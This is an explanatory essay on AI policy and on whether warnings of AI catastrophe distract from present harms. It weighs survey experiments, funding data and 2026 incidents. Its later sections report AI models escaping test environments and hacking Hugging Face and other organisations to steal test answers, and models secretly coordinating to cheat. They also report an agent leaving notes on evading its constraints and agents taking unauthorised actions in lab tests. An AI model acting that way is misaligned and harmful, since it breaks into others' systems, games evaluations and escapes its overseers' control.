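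The Fable episode was worse for the company, because a government body had tested the model before its release without objecting. Security experts urged the administration to restore access, arguing that the ban hurt people defending computer systems more than it hurt attackers. The restrictions were temporary, but the British government began to study what losing access to American models would cost its economy. At the G7 summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed America's recognition of AI's dangers but called the decision "in some regards strictly nationalist".

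The shock prompted some officials to write clearer rules. Within a week, Anthropic and the White House were working on shared tests for how serious a jailbreak is, and Representative Josh Gottheimer was preparing a bill to make safety testing mandatory. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't judge it.

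Laws passed after a shock may also take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the time horizon of AI systems kept doubling every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, it would grow about 23-fold in that time (2^4.5 ≈ 23).

More public attention to AI risk doesn't necessarily lead to better rules. The policy writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, warns that campaigners who try to make AI a big political issue also make policy less predictable. Alexander McCoy replied that people in AI circles have too little faith in democracy and in ordinary people's ability to understand their own interests.

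### The case for waiting for evidence

Early rules can regulate the wrong thing. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, because in 2023 larger training runs were the main way to make models more capable. A year later, reasoning models were improving by using more computation to answer each question instead. A strict law based on the size of training runs could have burdened some harmless models and missed some dangerous ones. Sacks's worry about queues for approval also has some merit, although Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

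Acting after a demonstration is not a distortion either. Mythos was real evidence that AI could help people break into important computer systems, and a government that took the danger more seriously afterwards was right to do so. It is harder to say whether officials should have anticipated the danger. Researchers had warned for years that AI models would become relevant to national security, and had proposed many ways for governments to respond.

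A government can prepare rules before it imposes them. Suppose drafting and testing a plan for dangerous models costs $20 million, and improvising after a shock causes $200 million of avoidable damage. If the plan has a 50% chance of suiting the model that causes the shock, having it ready saves an average of $100 million per shock. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of a shock is above 20%. An official who thought in 2025 that AI was overhyped could still have put the chance that high.

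Rules that depend on what a model can do also avoid some of the problems of acting early. If a review were compulsory only for models that passed a stated test of hacking skill, companies with weaker models would have to do little more than take the test. The rule would apply whether a model gained the skill from a larger training run or from thinking for longer. Officials would still have to choose the test and keep it up to date, but they could do this more carefully before a model like Mythos appeared than in the 90 minutes they reportedly gave Anthropic over Fable.

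## Whether inflated claims direct safety attention to the wrong risks

Warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe don't seem to make people less concerned about the harm it already does. But the best evidence comes from survey experiments, which can't show whether the same is true in newsrooms, foundations and parliaments. Even if governments and donors give AI risk plenty of attention, they could focus on the wrong risks.

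### The critics' case

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes an industry's grandest claims at face value. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, explains that such warnings about AI also work as marketing. A company that says its next model might escape human control is telling investors that the model will be extremely capable. Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon report in *Technology hypes* that Vinsel also regards criti-hype as a business model for academics. The worry that hype misdirects attention is older than the present AI boom. They recall that in 2007 Alfred Nordmann warned that futuristic "tunnel visions" of nanotechnology would draw ethical scrutiny away from more pressing issues.

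In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict doom make the same mistake of treating AI as a single force that acts by itself. Bender and Hanna would rather ask what a particular system automates, and why. They think talk of speculative futures distracts from harms people already face, such as closer workplace surveillance and the use of artists' work as training material.

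*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes a kind of hype that, unlike ordinary hype, may never be tested by a disappointing product. This "deep hype" consists of promises that the technology will transform civilisation at some undefined date. Hardly anyone can check these promises now, so investment and attention continue. According to the paper, predictions of extinction help sustain deep hype by making the technology seem inevitable and letting executives pose as humanity's guardians, and they also displace concern about biased software, environmental damage and lost jobs. The paper draws on statements and documents from leaders in the field, and doesn't measure how much attention the other issues lost.

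Thais (2024) makes a similar argument about research in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*. Thais argues that talk of imminent AGI helps companies working on AI safety raise a great deal of money, while organisations working on harms from software already in use get little. For example, a county in Pennsylvania used software to flag children at risk of mistreatment and choose which families to investigate. Two years passed before anyone discovered that reports had overstated its accuracy and that it made far more errors about Black families. Funding and researchers are limited, so work on one question leaves less for others.

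If this is right, the damage could last. Klonick points out that regulations are hard to replace once a government adopts them, as with the rules that produced cookie notices on websites.

### False, self-interested or distracting

People who call a warning "hype" may mean that it is false, that somebody profits from it, or that it distracts from other problems. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, someone who sells fire extinguishers profits from warning that a building could burn down, but the building may still be a fire hazard, and the warning may or may not distract the tenants from a broken lift.

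Self-interest makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The company would warn us 90% of the time if the model were dangerous, but also 60% of the time if it were harmless, because the claim attracts investors. The company's warning would therefore raise our estimate only to 27%. A warning from an outside tester who flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would raise it to 69%.

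Experts disagree about whether the most extreme warnings are true. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One said it was ruling out a catastrophe as impossible. Another said that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI.

The claim about distraction is the easiest to test, because it concerns what people do now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of it into two steps. Talk of existential risk has to increase hype and investment, and that increase has to reduce work on present harms. The paper gives reasons to doubt both steps. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, so the two could have risen together even if neither affected the other. More investment in AI also doesn't necessarily reduce work on its present harms.

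### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024.

1. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.
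2. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.
3. Hoes and Gilardi estimated how much each set of headlines changed the ratings.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms.

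| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second experiment (3,000) | Third experiment (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was clearly different from zero after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, and without the correction, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if all were false.

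The second experiment's estimate of −0.42 is the critics' strongest result, and it narrowly missed significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051). But the estimate in the larger third experiment was slightly positive, and its *P* value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A drop as large as 0.42 therefore looks unlikely, at least among Americans. The third experiment had no British participants, who made up half of the second experiment's sample.

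Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present problems. "Automatically" is a sensible qualification, because the experiments have limits. Reading five headlines may not have the same effect as years of coverage. The control group read nothing, so part of any effect may come from reading about AI at all. The participants were members of the public on a paid survey site, who don't decide what a newspaper prints or a foundation funds.

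The separate scales are a more serious limitation. Participants could give both bias and extinction a 9, whereas a minister has to divide limited time between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings, which force a choice, in the earlier experiments, but their main results come from the separate ratings. The experiments are good evidence that people can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of time or money.

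The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reaches much the same view. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple explanation in which individuals get distracted, but says it is unsettled how institutions' agendas, funding and regulation are affected. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

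### Laws, grants and searches

Warnings about extinction became much more prominent in spring 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. If such warnings crowd out other concerns, attention to AI's present harms should have fallen in the following months.

Attention to present harms didn't suffer much in American policy. President Biden's October 2023 order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as tests of powerful models, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said beforehand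 that existing international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms, which is a reasonable division of work if those bodies do handle them.

Grants didn't obviously shrink either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over what period. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were also higher after the spring than before it, but searches for lethal autonomous weapons were lower.

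All of this is weak evidence, because interest in all aspects of AI was growing. If the boom alone would have doubled searches about bias, but talk of extinction held the increase to 50%, the figures would still show a rise even though talk of extinction had diverted attention from bias, as critics fear. A better test would be whether newspapers or parliamentary committees that took up existential risk then gave less attention to present harms than similar ones that didn't. There doesn't seem to be a published study of this kind.

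Safety research attracts far more money than it used to, as Thais says, but a funding gap between two fields doesn't show that one took money from the other. Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few donors, such as Dustin Moskovitz, whose grant-maker also funds global health. If these donors had never heard of existential risk, much of that money might have gone to malaria rather than to studies of biased software. It is more plausible that safety research draws people away from other work, because a doctoral student usually picks one subject and stays with it for years.

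### Using "hype" as a reason to stop looking

Conversely, people may dismiss a sound warning because it resembles marketing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the replies its author received after posting about related incidents. Some people called the hack a marketing stunt. Others said a statistical system can't intend anything, or that the models were only imitating science fiction from their training data. Platformer calls such arguments "invitations to stop thinking about AI", since none of them makes the hack less dangerous to the hacked company.

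That columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. A reader could accuse him of self-interest too, but that wouldn't change whether the hack happened.

The suspicion of marketing had some basis, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and its announcement presented a security failure as proof of its models' capability. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who wrote that if he had committed a computer crime, "my press release would have been written by lawyers, not my marketing team". Before Anthropic's own share sale, *Against credulous AI hype* similarly suggested that the company was publishing claims about an unreleased model to build excitement for something that wasn't ready.

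These criticisms are about how companies describe events, and they become a problem when people use them to decide what happened. Hugging Face had reported the attack five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and had gone to the police, so the evidence never depended on OpenAI's word alone.

An older dismissal shows how the label can spread from a bad argument to a whole subject. In *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction*, a June 2024 episode of the podcast Bender makes with Hanna, Bender and her guest, the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib, attacked a Google DeepMind paper on whether language models might deceive people intentionally. They objected that it was bad science and that the company had avoided peer review. Those objections may have been right, and later findings don't make the paper any better. But a listener who concluded that nobody needed to test models for deception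 would have been wrong. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had found agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions in tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. The institute has no model to sell, so its finding is harder to dismiss as marketing.

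### Which warnings the escapes of 2026 bore out

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. They found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, used stolen credentials, and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards for the test.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), the instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests. Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000,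 but that rate is a poor measure of how readily a model would escape, because it depends on how often somebody left the internet connected.

The escapes strongly support the warning that a model may pursue an assigned goal in ways its makers never wanted. OpenAI's models committed a serious break-in to do well on a test. Anthropic's older models kept hacking after finding evidence that they had reached the real internet, while the newest model involved stopped. People who warned that AI would learn to attack real companies without human help were also right.

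So were people who had warned about careless companies, many of whom are sceptical of talk about superintelligence. Klonick thinks the incident showed ordinary firms cutting corners, and quotes a security expert who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) adds that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had set up a secret message board to swap ideas for cheating. Carelessness and capability are compatible explanations, because weak containment matters much more if a model can get into another company's systems.

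The warning that AI will develop goals of its own and turn on people has much less support. Anthropic saw no evidence in its three cases of a model pursuing its own goal. Reuters, as quoted by Platformer, reported that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on getting free of the company's constraints. That is closer to the warning, but Reuters couldn't establish whether the notes were linked to the attack on Hugging Face, and an agent might write such notes simply because the constraints got in the way of its task.

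These events make it more believable that a capable system can escape from a place its makers thought was secure, which is one part of the story behind the prediction that AI will kill everyone. None of them tests the prediction itself. Someone who had dismissed escape as science fiction should now take the rest of the story somewhat more seriously, without treating it as proven.

### When one risk crowds out another

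Whether attention to catastrophic AI risks crowds out attention to present harms depends on where the extra attention comes from. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI a week, eight on present harms and two on catastrophe, and then increases the catastrophe stories to five. If it still runs only ten AI stories, those about present harms fall from eight to five. If it takes the space from sports coverage instead, the stories about present harms can stay at eight. They could also increase if the catastrophe stories make editors more interested in AI generally.

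Suppose each extra story about catastrophe increases total AI coverage by *k* stories. Coverage of present harms then changes by *k* − 1 stories. If the total is fixed, *k* is 0. Catastrophe stories crowd out some coverage of present harms whenever *k* is below 1.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues in effect that *k* is usually above 1. Hoes and Gilardi's results on individual worry fit a value of about 1, or perhaps slightly more. Spending on safety has grown severalfold since 2023, and foundations that fund work on present harms have also made new commitments, so philanthropy as a whole clearly does not have a fixed budget for AI.

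Attention is fixed or nearly fixed over short periods and when it depends on scarce people. A two-day summit has only so many sessions, and a government institute can't double its expert staff in a month. Attention may also be limited in Congress, where members can introduce as many AI bills as they like but only a few get a vote. Crowding-out there would affect which bills pass, so a count of the bills introduced would miss it.

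Attention to present harms also overlaps with attention to catastrophic risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts could each choose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), compared with 12.5% for each risk if choices had been spread evenly. All three are present problems that could also contribute to a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that harms from existing systems can make existential risks worse.

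The same rule can therefore serve people with very different fears. Klonick argues that dramatic warnings steer lawmakers towards "kill switches" for AI when they should require incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to others. But at least one bill combines a kill switch with incident reports. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress proposed the day after OpenAI's disclosure, would require large AI companies to build a way of shutting their systems down and to report safety incidents.

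Nearly all the evidence against crowding-out comes from 2023 and 2024, when attention to AI was growing fast enough to leave room for every concern. A long slump in attention would be a harder test, because people worried about biased software and people worried about extinction would have to compete for less of editors' and legislators' time.
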